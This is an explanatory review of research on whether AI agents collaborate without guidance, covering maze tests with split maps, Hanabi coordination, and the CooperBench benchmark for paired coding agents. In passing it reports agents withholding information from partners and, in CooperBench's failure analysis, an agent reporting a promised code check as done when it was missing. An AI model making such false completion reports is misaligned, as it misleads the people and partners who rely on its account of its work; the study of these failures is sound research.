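# Whether AI models can collaborate without being told how, and how to tell scaffolding from capability

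## What does it mean to say that an AI model can collaborate?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools or sending messages. Agents collaborate when they work towards a shared goal that depends on what each of them does. Developers increasingly build systems out of several agents, which may come from different companies and hold different information, so nobody can specify in advance how they should interact in every situation. In tests during 2025, many models that did a task well alone did worse when they had to share it with a partner, and many improved when they had help coordinating. Researchers still disagree about what that need for help shows.

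In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents the same maze as a grid of text symbols but hid roughly half the cells from each, so that only the two maps together showed every wall. The agents could write to each other in any form they liked, and both had to agree on a move before it counted. In one exchange between two copies of the model grok-3, one agent gave its coordinates as row, then column, without saying so, while the other used column, then row. They were in effect describing different mazes, but the mistake didn't show at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same in either order.

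Most of the models in that study could solve at least part of such a maze alone. The small OpenAI model gpt-4.1-mini could solve the mazes alone, but two copies of it working together did far worse than two copies of the stronger o3. The result improved considerably when o3 wrote the opening message and gpt-4.1-mini then replaced it. That message mainly established the coordinates, and it could not have given away the route because o3 had seen only half the map.

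Perhaps gpt-4.1-mini lacks an ability that o3 has, or perhaps it only failed to propose a shared coordinate system, since it evidently could work within one once it had it. The prompt, which told the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry up, may also have contributed. Choosing between these explanations requires terms that researchers do not all use in the same way.

### The model and what surrounds it

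*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to tools, memory and other agents. When the model outputs a request to edit a file or run a program, the harness executes it and returns the result. In a team, the harness also delivers messages between agents. The same model in two different harnesses makes two different agents, which may get different scores.

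Guidance means instructions on how to collaborate, beyond the goal and the rules of the task. In the maze game, "both agents must agree on each move" is a rule, whereas "settle on a coordinate system before you move" would be guidance. Scaffolding is broader and covers everything outside the model that structures its work, including guidance, protocols, the harness and any automated steps. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that most multi-agent systems rely on scaffolding from developers or users to manage coordination, through either strict workflows or active supervision. A team's success in such a system may owe as much to the developer as to the models.

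The word "scaffolding" comes from research on tutoring. In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) used it for an adult's help that lets a child do something otherwise out of reach, in their case building a wooden pyramid puzzle. They expected the child to need less of this help over time. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) treats the withdrawal of help, which later writers named "fading", as part of the definition. Pea calls permanent support "distributed intelligence" and credits the achievement to the person and the tools together. By that standard, much of what AI developers call scaffolding is misnamed, because a model with fixed weights doesn't learn a protocol by following it and someone has to supply the protocol again next time.

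### Grounding, and work with strangers

The mix-up over rows and columns was a failure of grounding. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, take the term from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who describe grounding as the process by which people reach enough mutual understanding for their current purposes. People build common ground, which includes shared beliefs, assumptions and goals and a shared sense of the situation, by proposing things, asking questions, acknowledging what others say and repairing misunderstandings.

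In the maze, grounding requires the agents to share a way of referring to places, a picture of what each cell contains, and an understanding of which move they have just agreed on. Partners who share a coordinate system can still disagree about whether a particular cell is a wall. o3's opening message covered much of this, with a full notation, the starting position, a request for the missing cells and proposed next steps. gpt-4.1-mini's opening message only explained what the map symbols meant.

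Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that breakdowns of this kind come from the design of the interaction as well as from the model, because repair is hard when the setting does not show what each side has understood. They base this on 16 interviews with practitioners about work between people and language models, and did not measure model performance. The interviews give good reason to examine the setting of a test, but they do not show how much of a failure the setting explains.

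Grounding is harder with a stranger. The field of ad hoc teamwork studies agents that must join unfamiliar teammates with no prior agreement on how to work together. In much of the older research, agents had either no direct channel of communication or only a narrow, known protocol. Davidson and colleagues present their mazes as a test of whether language models have picked up the skill when agents can communicate without either restriction. A neighbouring field, zero-shot coordination, studies, mostly in games, whether agents work well with partners they have never met or trained with.

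An agent that trains only with copies of itself tends to settle on private conventions, which work well with those copies but can fail with other partners. The card game Hanabi illustrates this. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, the players may give only a limited number of hints, and a perfect team score is 25. Chirra and colleagues report results for programs trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts a program by trial and reward. These programs averaged 24.5 when paired with themselves, 15.6 with programs from separate runs of the same training, and 4.0 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-built program that follows conventions human players use. Only the partner changed, so it is incomplete to claim that an agent can collaborate without specifying the partner.

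### What a low team score can reflect

When a team of agents fails, the agents may just be bad at the task. To check, researchers measure a solo baseline, which is how well one agent does the same work alone, and subtract the team's success rate from it. The difference is called the collaboration gap. If an agent succeeds alone on 80 tasks in 100 and a pair succeeds on 50, the gap is 30 points. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the agents collaborate well. When Khatua and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same program, one of the five models they tested showed no significant gap because it did badly alone as well.

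Agents that are good at a task may still lack the skills to work with others, such as asking the right partner for the right information, saying what they mean, and noticing when a partner has misunderstood.

An agent may also have that skill and still not help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested agents that need information held by other agents. An agent loses nothing by sending information, and the instructions tell everyone to maximise the group's revenue. Agents running on some models still withheld information. The group's total revenue can't be used to tell whether an agent withheld information or never understood the request. Readiness to help can be called "cooperation", as long as the word describes what an agent does and implies nothing about feelings towards its partners.

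Some papers define these terms differently. In their glossary, Khatua and colleagues define collaboration as working together towards a shared goal, cooperation as the same thing with the possibility of altruistic help outside one's own job, and coordination as the capability to act and communicate in accordance with others. Yadav and colleagues use "competence" narrowly, for an agent's skill at requesting information and submitting finished tasks. Two papers that both report a failure of cooperation may therefore mean different things.

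"Competence" also has an older and broader meaning: what someone can do under suitable conditions, as opposed to their performance on a given occasion. In this sense it is the same as capability. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) describes a 1984 study in which psychologists watched 17 mothers and infants play turn-taking games every month as the infants aged from 8 to 16 months. Infants could find their hidden mother during the game at least a month before they showed the same skill in a less interactive test. A researcher who used only the test would have recorded the skill as absent for that month.

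The corresponding measurements for agents are unaided performance, where they get only the goal, the rules and a way to communicate, and aided performance, where they also get guidance or other scaffolding. People disagree about whether a good aided score proves that the model had the capability all along.

### Three readings of "by default"

People who say that models do or do not collaborate "by default" can mean at least three things:

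- Without training aimed at collaboration. Nobody has adjusted the model for teamwork. Outsiders can rarely confirm this for commercial models, whose makers do not publish everything about their training.
- Without guidance beyond the goal. The agents know what they have to achieve and work out for themselves how to do it together.
- Without a special harness. The model runs in ordinary software that nobody built to manage a team.

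A model can do well on one reading and poorly on another, as it did in another Hanabi experiment. Chirra and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, the company's standard coding harness, and gave it up to two hours to write a program that would play with unknown partners, without changing the model's weights. The resulting programs averaged 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot. When the model also received a written description of the bot's conventions, the average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The higher score is near-complete success by default if "by default" means "without a special harness," but the description counts as guidance, so 14.87 is the relevant score if it means "without guidance."

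Training a model to collaborate does not guarantee that it will collaborate well. Researchers designed off-belief learning for coordination with unseen partners, but the programs it trained averaged between 5 and 6 with the same bot.

It would be unfair to count the whole gap between 14.87 and 20.25 as missing skill. The conventions are partly facts about how the partner plays, and a gifted human player who had never heard of them would also misread some hints. The maze is different because any coordinate system would have worked, and the agents had everything they needed to choose one.

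All three readings also have unclear boundaries. Even without the written conventions, the instructions told the model to expect partners with other strategies and to avoid relying on a private convention, which is already a kind of advice. The ordinary harness helped too, by letting the models run their programs, look at the results and revise. In all 30 combinations of model and game setting, independently written programs played together better after revision than on the first attempt.

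### A scale of help

Help comes in degrees, so describing how much an agent had is more useful than sorting tests into guided and unguided. Experiments on collaboration have used roughly six levels of help.

1. Goal only. The agents get the goal, the rules and a way to communicate. In the basic condition of Yadav and colleagues, they learn how the environment works and that they should cooperate to maximise total revenue.
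2. General advice. Someone adds a hint about working together without laying down steps. The warning against private conventions in Hanabi belongs here. So, arguably, does a line in the maze prompt telling the agents that they will need to share information and coordinate their movements, although Davidson and colleagues describe their test as unguided.
3. A written protocol. The agents receive the steps themselves. Yadav and colleagues used three short lines: request what you need from those who have it, send what others request, submit a task as soon as you can. The Hanabi conventions, which came with worked examples, are a much longer document of the same kind.
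4. An opening move by a stronger partner. Nobody states a procedure, but a better collaborator starts the exchange and the weaker agent continues in the same manner, as gpt-4.1-mini did after o3.
5. Automation of one side of the exchange. Software sends every necessary request on the agents' behalf, or answers every request truthfully, and the model handles only the other half.
6. Extra training. Developers change the model itself. Davidson and colleagues mention two projects from 2025 that used reinforcement learning to make language models better at collaborating with people.

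The list is roughly ordered from the help that replaces the least collaborative work to the help that replaces the most, though a long protocol may supply more than a brief opening message does. Extra training also differs in kind from everything above it because it changes the model, so any later success belongs to the altered model.

Research on tutoring offers a precedent for using such a scale as a measurement. *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes a computer tutor for algebra with five levels of hint, from general feedback to a demonstration of the next step. If a pupil succeeded after a level 3 hint, the next hint came from level 2, and if the pupil asked for more help, it came from level 4. Among 42 pupils, those who had scored higher on an algebra test beforehand tended to need less explicit hints (a correlation of −0.49), so the level of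 help a pupil needed indicated something about what the pupil knew.

Testing learners with assistance can also reveal differences between those who score the same without it. Pea recalls the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's observation that children who do equally well alone may differ in how far they get with help. Similarly, two models could have the same poor team score, but one might need only a sentence of advice to succeed while the other still fails with a full protocol.

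To find that out, a researcher has to try the levels in turn. In the maze experiment, Davidson and colleagues went straight from their basic prompt to an opening message by o3, without trying a written protocol in between, so nobody knows whether a line telling gpt-4.1-mini to agree on coordinates first would have worked as well.

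## Do models that solve a problem alone solve it with a partner?

Almost all of the 32 models that Davidson and colleagues tested in a maze did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The models ranged from small open ones to the strongest commercial models of the time. Davidson and colleagues released the study in November 2025 and later published it at COLM 2026, a conference on language models.

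### How the maze test works

The task comes from psychology, where researchers have used mazes since the 1980s to study how conversation partners settle on a common way of describing things. People can describe a maze by row and column or by what its paths look like, and neither way is more correct. But anyone can check whether a route reaches the goal. A single agent can also solve a maze, which isn't true of many team tasks, so researchers can measure a solo baseline.

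Most of the mazes were 6×6 grids in which about 30% of the cells were walls and the best route took seven to nine steps. Each agent's map showed the start and the goal, with question marks for the cells hidden from that agent. Under the rules in the prompt, the agents had to agree on every move and write a particular word once they reached the goal, and stepping into a wall ended the game. The agents took turns writing, for up to 50 turns, and at each turn a model had its own map, the rules and the conversation so far.

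Free conversation is hard to score because pairs describe moves differently. One pair may write "down", another may write "(2,1)", and another may count rows from the bottom. Davidson and colleagues had a third model, gpt-4.1, read each transcript and extract the moves both agents had agreed on. A program then tried those moves under many possible conventions and kept the reading most favourable to the pair. An odd notation therefore didn't lower a pair's score, as long as both agents shared it and it was among the conventions the program tried.

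The main score gives partial credit. If *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance from the last valid position to the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. If the shortest route is 8 steps and a pair stops with 2 steps left, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and a pair that ends up further from the goal than it started gets a negative score. The study also reports how often pairs solved the maze completely, which matters a good deal for the weaker models.

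### Why one solo baseline is not enough

Each model worked under three conditions:

- **Full map alone.** One agent gets the complete maze.
- **Split map alone.** One agent gets both half-maps and has to combine them.
- **Split map with a copy.** Two agents running on the same model get one half-map each.

Combining two half-maps is difficult in itself, and about a third of the models did significantly worse with the split map than with the full one even when they worked alone. Anyone who compared only a model's solo results on the full map with the team's results would count that difficulty as a failure to collaborate. The better comparison is between a model working alone on the split map and the same model working on it with a copy of itself. The total information is the same in both cases, and the main change is that two agents have to share the work.

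But the solo and paired tasks also differ in other ways. An agent working alone submits a whole route, then gets a second prompt asking it to check and correct the route. A pair commits to each move as soon as both agents agree on it, and gets no prompt to review its moves. Each member of a pair also works from a map with gaps, at least until its partner fills them in, and gaps seem to cause trouble even for agents working alone. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which describes single agents in partly hidden mazes, even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it already knew about.

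So the measured gap probably includes some difficulty with moving step by step and with missing cells, as well as any difficulty with partners. Davidson and colleagues did not include a useful extra control, a single agent that holds both half-maps but has to move one cell at a time. The solo prompt also contained the instruction to hurry, so that instruction can't explain the gap by itself, although haste may do more harm to agents that need a few messages for preliminaries.

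### What happened to the 32 models

Half of the 32 models solved the full mazes almost perfectly alone, but nearly all 32 did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The table gives team results for some of the models. "Distilled" means that, according to public information, the developer trained the model to imitate a larger one.

| Model | Distilled? | Average score with a copy | Mazes fully solved with a copy |
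|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | No | 0.99 | 97% |
| grok-4 | No | 0.92 | 84% |
| grok-3-mini | Reportedly not | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | No | 0.88 | 66% |
| gpt-5-mini | Yes | 0.86 | 67% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | No | 0.84 | 74% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | Yes | 0.76 | 64% |
| gpt-4.1 | No | 0.55 | 23% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | No | 0.48 | 23% |
| grok-3 | No | 0.41 | 13% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Yes | 0.39 | 1% |
| gpt-5-nano | Yes | 0.38 | 5% |
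| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | Yes | 0.36 | 4% |

The weaker pairs look much worse in the last column than in the average score. Two copies of gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.39 but finished only one maze in a hundred, because the score gives credit for partial progress. On an 8-step route, three good steps followed by a mistake earn 0.375.

Davidson and colleagues single out distilled models as the worst affected and suggest that distillation loses something that collaboration needs. The drops from gpt-5 to gpt-5-nano and from gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-2.5-flash-lite fit that idea. But gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash are distilled too, and both did far better than gpt-4.1, claude-sonnet-4 and grok-3, which are not. Distilled models are also smaller than the models they imitate, and the effects of size and distillation can't be separated in this study. Extended reasoning is a third possible explanation,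 because "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, also tended to do better.

Size alone doesn't predict the results either. Two copies of grok-3-mini scored more than twice as high as two copies of grok-3. Kimi-k2, a large open model, also scored lower than grok-3-mini.

Two copies of gpt-5 solved 97% of the mazes without guidance, and the few recorded failures came from the scoring program, which didn't recognise coordinates written as "r1c1". When Davidson and colleagues enlarged the mazes to 8×8 and 10×10, gpt-5 pairs did almost as well as before, while pairs of o3, grok-3-mini, gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-pro did considerably worse. One model available in 2025 could therefore do this task with a partner about as well as alone, but that doesn't show that it could do the same on a harder task. Davidson and colleagues expect wider gaps between solo and paired performance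 in realistic work, for instance when each of two coding agents can see only some of the files, which is close to what CooperBench tests.

### How the conversations went wrong

The mix-up between two copies of grok-3 over rows and columns was only part of the problem. The agents started in a corner and could only move right or down. Only the agent that wrote first could see that the cell to the right was open, and only its partner could see that the cell below was a wall.

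The first agent, which wrote coordinates with the row first, mistakenly listed the cell below the start as open when its map showed a question mark there. It then proposed moving right to (1,2), the only legal move. Its partner wrote the column first, so it had listed the wall below the start as (1,2), and it rejected the move. It suggested going down to (2,1) instead, relying on the first agent's false report that this cell was clear. The first agent agreed that (1,2) must be a wall "even though it appears as a path on mine", apologised for suggesting it, and called the move down safe.

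Both agents had maps of the same maze. If both had read their maps correctly and used the same coordinates, they could not have contradicted each other about a cell, so the contradiction was good evidence of an earlier error. The first agent instead reasoned that a cell marked as a wall on either map must be a wall, and so discarded a correct observation. Asking which number stood for the row would probably have exposed the confusion.

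Other models handled the same kind of conflict better. When grok-3-mini proposed a move to (2,2), its partner gemini-2.5-flash objected that the cell was a wall. grok-3-mini replied that the map its partner had shared showed the cell as open, and asked again for agreement. gemini-2.5-flash then checked its map and admitted misreading it.

About half of the conversations that Davidson and colleagues checked for disagreements contained one. Disputes about facts were more common when a medium-strength model wrote first than when a weak or strong one did. They attribute this to strong models leaving less room for confusion when they open, and to weak ones tending to go along with whatever their partner writes. If they are right, a low rate of disagreement isn't by itself a sign of good collaboration.

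### Does grounding explain the scores?

Davidson and colleagues also measured grounding, since a few striking transcripts can't show that poor grounding causes low scores in general. They took 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings, covering 13 models, and had language models label what each agent did. An agent earned one point each for agreeing with its partner on where the start and goal were, sharing its map, and trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned 2 more points for merging the maps at the outset, or 1 for doing it gradually. Dividing the total by 8 gives a grounding score between 0 and 1. If both agents agree on the start and goal and both share their maps, but only one merges them, and does so gradually, the pair scores (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.75.

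Pairings with higher grounding scores did better in the maze, with a correlation of 0.69. Conversations in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead had an average maze score of 0.75, compared with 0.47 when they moved cell by cell. In an analysis that controlled for each model's strength and maker, among other factors, planning ahead made no detectable difference when the grounding score was 0, but raised the maze score by about 0.24 when grounding was perfect. This makes sense, because a long plan is mostly guesswork until one of the agents has seen both halves of the map. Several of the smaller models, including gpt-4.1-mini, tended not to share their maps at all and asked about neighbouring cells as they went.

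These are correlations, and strong models may be good at both grounding and solving mazes for some other reason. Davidson and colleagues warn that one moderately strong hidden factor could weaken the result. The labels are also noisy. When a different model labelled the conversations, every relationship kept its direction but most became smaller. An experiment that changed the grounding but kept the models the same would be more convincing, and varying the order in which agents speak comes close to that.

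### Who speaks first

When o3 opened the conversation with gpt-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77. When gpt-4.1-mini opened, they averaged 0.62, and the share of mazes they solved completely fell from 52% to 31%. grok-3-mini and gpt-4.1 showed a similar difference, averaging 0.82 when grok-3-mini opened and 0.66 when gpt-4.1 did.

Transcripts suggest that a strong model that speaks second tends to adopt its partner's manner, even though it can refuse any bad move. In one game, gpt-4.1-mini began by suggesting a move to the right "to reveal more of the maze", although moving reveals nothing in this game. Its partner, o3, agreed and introduced coordinates, but described only a few nearby cells and proposed the next step. If o3 had spoken first, it would have laid out its whole map. gpt-4.1-mini also imitated o3, adopting its row and column notation when o3 wrote first.

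The effect of which model opens varies by pair. o3 and gpt-4.1 scored 0.76 whichever of them opened. A stronger model also isn't always a better opener. gemini-2.5-flash-lite did better when gemini-2.5-flash opened (0.71) than when the stronger gemini-2.5-pro did (0.54), and Davidson and colleagues point to the pro model's tendency to write very short messages. Two copies of gemini-2.5-pro did well enough with short messages, but a weaker partner apparently needed more detail.

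Two models can also do worse together than either does with a copy of itself, as gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite did when they scored around 0.3. In contrast, claude-sonnet-4 scored 0.86 when gemini-2.5-flash opened, but only 0.48 with a copy of itself. Two copies of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on.

### One good opening message

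In the relay experiment, Davidson and colleagues let a strong and a weak model talk for the first 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns, froze that part of the conversation, and replaced the strong model with another copy of the weak one. When the switch came after two turns, o3 contributed only its opening message, but that message substantially improved the performance of both gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini.

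Davidson and colleagues also ran the relay in reverse, with two weak models starting and o3 taking over from one of them. The switch helped less the longer the weak models had been talking, and after about four turns o3 struggled to recover the game. The researchers think imitation is the likely reason. A simpler possibility is that by then the pair had agreed on moves that no partner could undo, since walking into a wall ends the game. Telling these explanations apart would require looking only at games in which the weak models had not yet made a game-ending move.

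According to the paper, the opening message works by "reducing coordination to instruction-following for the weaker model", which only has to reply in the same way. In that message, o3 also writes out every cell on its half of the map, so its partner has both halves from the second turn onwards. The partner is then in much the same position as an agent working on the split map alone, a task gpt-4.1-mini could do.

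The relay is the study's best evidence that early grounding causes better results, because the weak models and the mazes stay the same and only the opening changes. It doesn't show which part of the opening improves the results, because the notation, the complete half-map and the request for missing cells are all introduced together, and nobody has tested them separately.

### Could the test itself have caused the gap?

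Developers train chat models to talk with people, and the software gives each message in a conversation a role. System messages contain general instructions, user messages come from the person, and assistant messages come from the model. There is no role for a colleague, so anyone who wants two models to talk has to fit the partner into one of these roles.

Davidson and colleagues considered presenting the partner as the user, which is the easiest solution, but worried that models would be too agreeable because training encourages them to please users. Another option was to give each model the conversation as a script and ask for the next line, but models rarely see that format in training. As a compromise, they used a system message to explain that the user is only passing on messages from another agent, and they labeled each of that agent's messages.

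The model is therefore told that its partner is another model, but the partner's messages still appear where a user's would, so habits learned with users may persist. The grok-3 agent that apologised and gave up a correct observation behaved much like an over-agreeable assistant with a mistaken user, though that may be a coincidence. Running the same pairs in all three formats would test this, but the study reports no such comparison. If the scores changed much between formats, part of what looks like weak collaboration would be a habit of deferring to users.

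All 32 models also got essentially the same prompt. This is fair in one sense, but Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that better instructions probably exist for particular models. Cohere's command-a sometimes wrote the finishing word too early because it hallucinated reaching the goal. By the time the researchers noticed, the experiments were too large to repeat with a clearer prompt, so they treat the scores of Cohere's models as lower bounds.

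The automatic grading is reasonably reliable. When gpt-4.1 graded a sample of team conversations as successes or failures three times, its grades agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement fell to 0.77 when o3 and gemini-2.5-flash were the additional graders. At least one grader disagreed with 29% of gpt-4.1's original success grades, compared with 5% of its failure grades. Replacing the original grades with a majority vote changed the average score by only about 0.01, so the averages are more reliable than the grade for any single game.

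The known scoring faults all lower the teams' scores. One involves gpt-5's unusual coordinates. Another arose because two copies of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes decided to split up and explore separately. The rules didn't forbid this, but the program couldn't handle it and recorded a failure. Manual checks suggest such cases are rare, and they could hardly explain why gpt-4.1-mini pairs finish only one maze in a hundred.

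Length limits are also unlikely to explain the failures. Conversations usually ended within 20 to 40 messages, the typical message was under 100 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one), and few failures came from reaching the 50-turn limit.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The models in the maze study all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them at the frontier. No published study appears to have repeated the full three-condition test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, October 2026), which used an altered version of the test with the same kind of 6×6 maze. It tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and two newer small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini.

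Their main interest was in what agents should send each other when they can't send everything. They prove that even perfect reasoners can go wrong if they may only name the answer they favour. Suppose Alice and Bob have to guess whether the answer to some question is yes. There are three hidden signs, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice knows the first and third and Bob knows the second. The probability of "yes" is

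0.5 + 0.20·*b*₁ + 0.15·*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10·*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

If the signs are +1, −1 and +1, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so "no" is the better guess. When they exchange probabilities, Alice sends 0.70, Bob lowers it to 0.55, and Alice, who can now work out Bob's sign, arrives at 0.45. When they exchange only their preferred answers, Alice sends "yes". Bob still estimates 0.55, so he also sends "yes". Alice learns nothing from this and repeats her answer. Pairs who exchange only answers choose the worse one a quarter of the time, though neither partner has made a mistake. A gap between solo and team results can therefore come from limits on what the agents can send each other.

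Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano on the mazes using free text, and both solved almost none. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the full map and no partner. This looks like the same gap between solo and paired performance, now in a newer model. It also helps with one doubt about the original study. The solo agent here moved one step at a time too, so moving that way is evidently not why GPT-5.4-nano fails with a partner.

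But the altered test is harder for teams. The agents exchange four messages before each move, and the last speaker's choice takes effect whether or not its partner agrees. Each agent receives only its partner's latest message, so it may no longer have a map its partner shared earlier. One wrong move ends the game with no partial credit, so an agent that is right nine times in ten would complete an 8-step route only 43% of the time. The solo baseline uses the full map, so the difference between solo and team scores also includes the difficulty of combining two halves.

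The GPT-4.1-mini result matches the earlier one, in which its pairs also finished almost no mazes. The GPT-5.4-nano result is only a reason to suspect that small models still have the problem. Shi and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with free text, so their results don't contradict its strong performance in the original test.

Results improved when agents sent probabilities for each move and a small program, trained on 100 mazes, corrected those probabilities before passing them on. After four messages, this at least doubled every model's success rate compared with uncorrected probabilities. However, some of the improvement has little to do with collaboration. The start is at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right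 worked about as well as the trained program. That rule relies on knowledge of the mazes that came from outside the model. This also suggests that the partial scores of weak pairs in the original study partly reflect the layout, since moving toward the opposite corner is usually a good guess.

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger 2026 model with human partners in a different maze experiment. The agent and the person each had one game piece and were asked to get either piece to the target in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the agent could move its own piece or give the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. Like Davidson and colleagues, they measured solo ability first. GPT 5.6 Sol solved all 50 solo mazes by the shortest route, while the much weaker Command R solved 22%.

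GPT 5.6 Sol always moved its own piece first when its route was as short as the person's or shorter. When the person's route was two steps shorter, it let them go first 82.5% of the time. Command R showed no such pattern. An agent that rarely involves its partner may therefore be dividing the work sensibly, and counting its requests for help would not show this. The human players were four of the paper's authors, so the numbers apply to those games and not to people in general. GPT 5.6 Sol could tell when its partner was better placed. But it could see the entire maze and both pieces, so it never had to establish common ground, which is the part of the task that defeated most of the 2025 models.

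## Why do teams of coding agents fail where one agent succeeds?

Two programmers have to agree on much more than partners in a maze, who only need to agree on a route, because each programmer's code must run together with the other's. Khatua and colleagues, at Stanford University and the software company SAP, built CooperBench to test whether coding agents can coordinate in this way. They released it in January 2026 and presented a revised version at COLM 2026 in October.

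### How CooperBench works

The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source programs written in Python, TypeScript, Go or Rust. Each task consists of two features to add to the same program, and each agent sees the description of only one. The features are small, and the researchers' reference solutions change about 52 lines on average, usually in one or two files. The features are also compatible, since the researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features and checked that it passed every test. But in 77% of tasks, the two reference solutions overlap and would conflict if someone merged them without changes.

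Each agent works in its own copy of the program for up to 100 actions and can't see its partner's copy. It can send a message at any time, in any words, which appears in the partner's next prompt. When both agents have finished, software merges their changes and runs both features' tests on the result. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. In the solo baseline, one agent gets both descriptions and builds both features.

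The merging software first uses git, the standard version-control tool, which combines changes automatically unless they touch the same block of lines. If the result fails, the software tries keeping both versions of the disputed lines, and then calls a small language model that can resolve trivial conflicts. A difference in indentation therefore shouldn't cause a pair of agents to fail.

### How large the gap is

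| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved in a pair | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the top two rows as 25% success in pairs, roughly half the solo rate. Their abstract gives the average drop as 30%, but it isn't clear where that number comes from. Across all five models, pairs solved 17% of tasks and single agents 32%, a drop of 15 percentage points, or 46% in relative terms. When the researchers give easy and hard tasks equal weight, the drop is 41%. The abstract of the COLM version instead says "at least 30%", which is consistent with the counts but understates the drop.

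The gap between solo agents and teams was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination when the coding is easy but have less to spare as it gets harder. The smaller gap on the hardest tasks can be explained by how they define difficulty. A task counts as difficult if few models solved it alone, so solo agents almost never succeed on the hardest tasks and teams can't do much worse.

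On 46 tasks from three of the feature groups, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop is unavoidable if each extra agent adds a feature that also has to work. If features succeed or fail independently, a 68.6% success rate for pairs means each feature works about 83% of the time. At that rate, three features would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual results are well below that, so adding agents probably also made each feature less likely to work, though the experiment was small.

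In the COLM version, the best models still failed about half the time when paired on tasks where each agent could build its assigned feature alone. For these models, that largely rules out the explanation that many pairs failed because one member couldn't write its own feature.

### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, with no measurable effect on how many tasks they completed. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks both with and without messaging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs did slightly better without messaging, succeeding on 27.3% of tasks compared with 25.9% with it.

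With ordinary git merging and no repairs afterwards, however, messaging raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%, because agents that talked caused fewer merge conflicts. The advantage disappeared when software repaired the conflicts, since silent pairs then got the same benefit. The finding that communication doesn't help is therefore partly a result of CooperBench's merging step, and a programming team without such repairs would have benefited from messaging.

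Early plans seemed especially useful. When an agent stated a plan in the first turn, 29.4% of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise, and the difference appeared in seven of eight difficulty bands. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions for each plan they stated. Khatua and colleagues plausibly interpret the questions as a symptom of trouble rather than a cause, but all of these findings are correlations.

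Agents have to agree on what to build as well as where to edit, and one failure in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages from templates, shows the difference. Jinja can group a list of users by city. One agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city. Its partner had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines of code.

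The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and worked out in detail who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options in its own version. It then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The correct default was off, to match Jinja's existing sorting function. The first agent had indicated this but never got its partner to confirm it, and neither noticed the discrepancy. According to Khatua and colleagues, a single message giving the exact default would have prevented the failure.

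### What went wrong in 50 failed runs

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and gave each one a main cause.

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent failed to do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as done with a tick, but the merged code didn't contain it.
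- **Communication (26%).** Necessary information never got across. In one run an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and its partner never answered.

These percentages represent only 21, 16 and 13 of the 50 runs, so their order could easily change in another sample. The labels also depend on judgement. If an agent makes a false report and its partner builds on it without asking for the code, either agent could be blamed for the failure.

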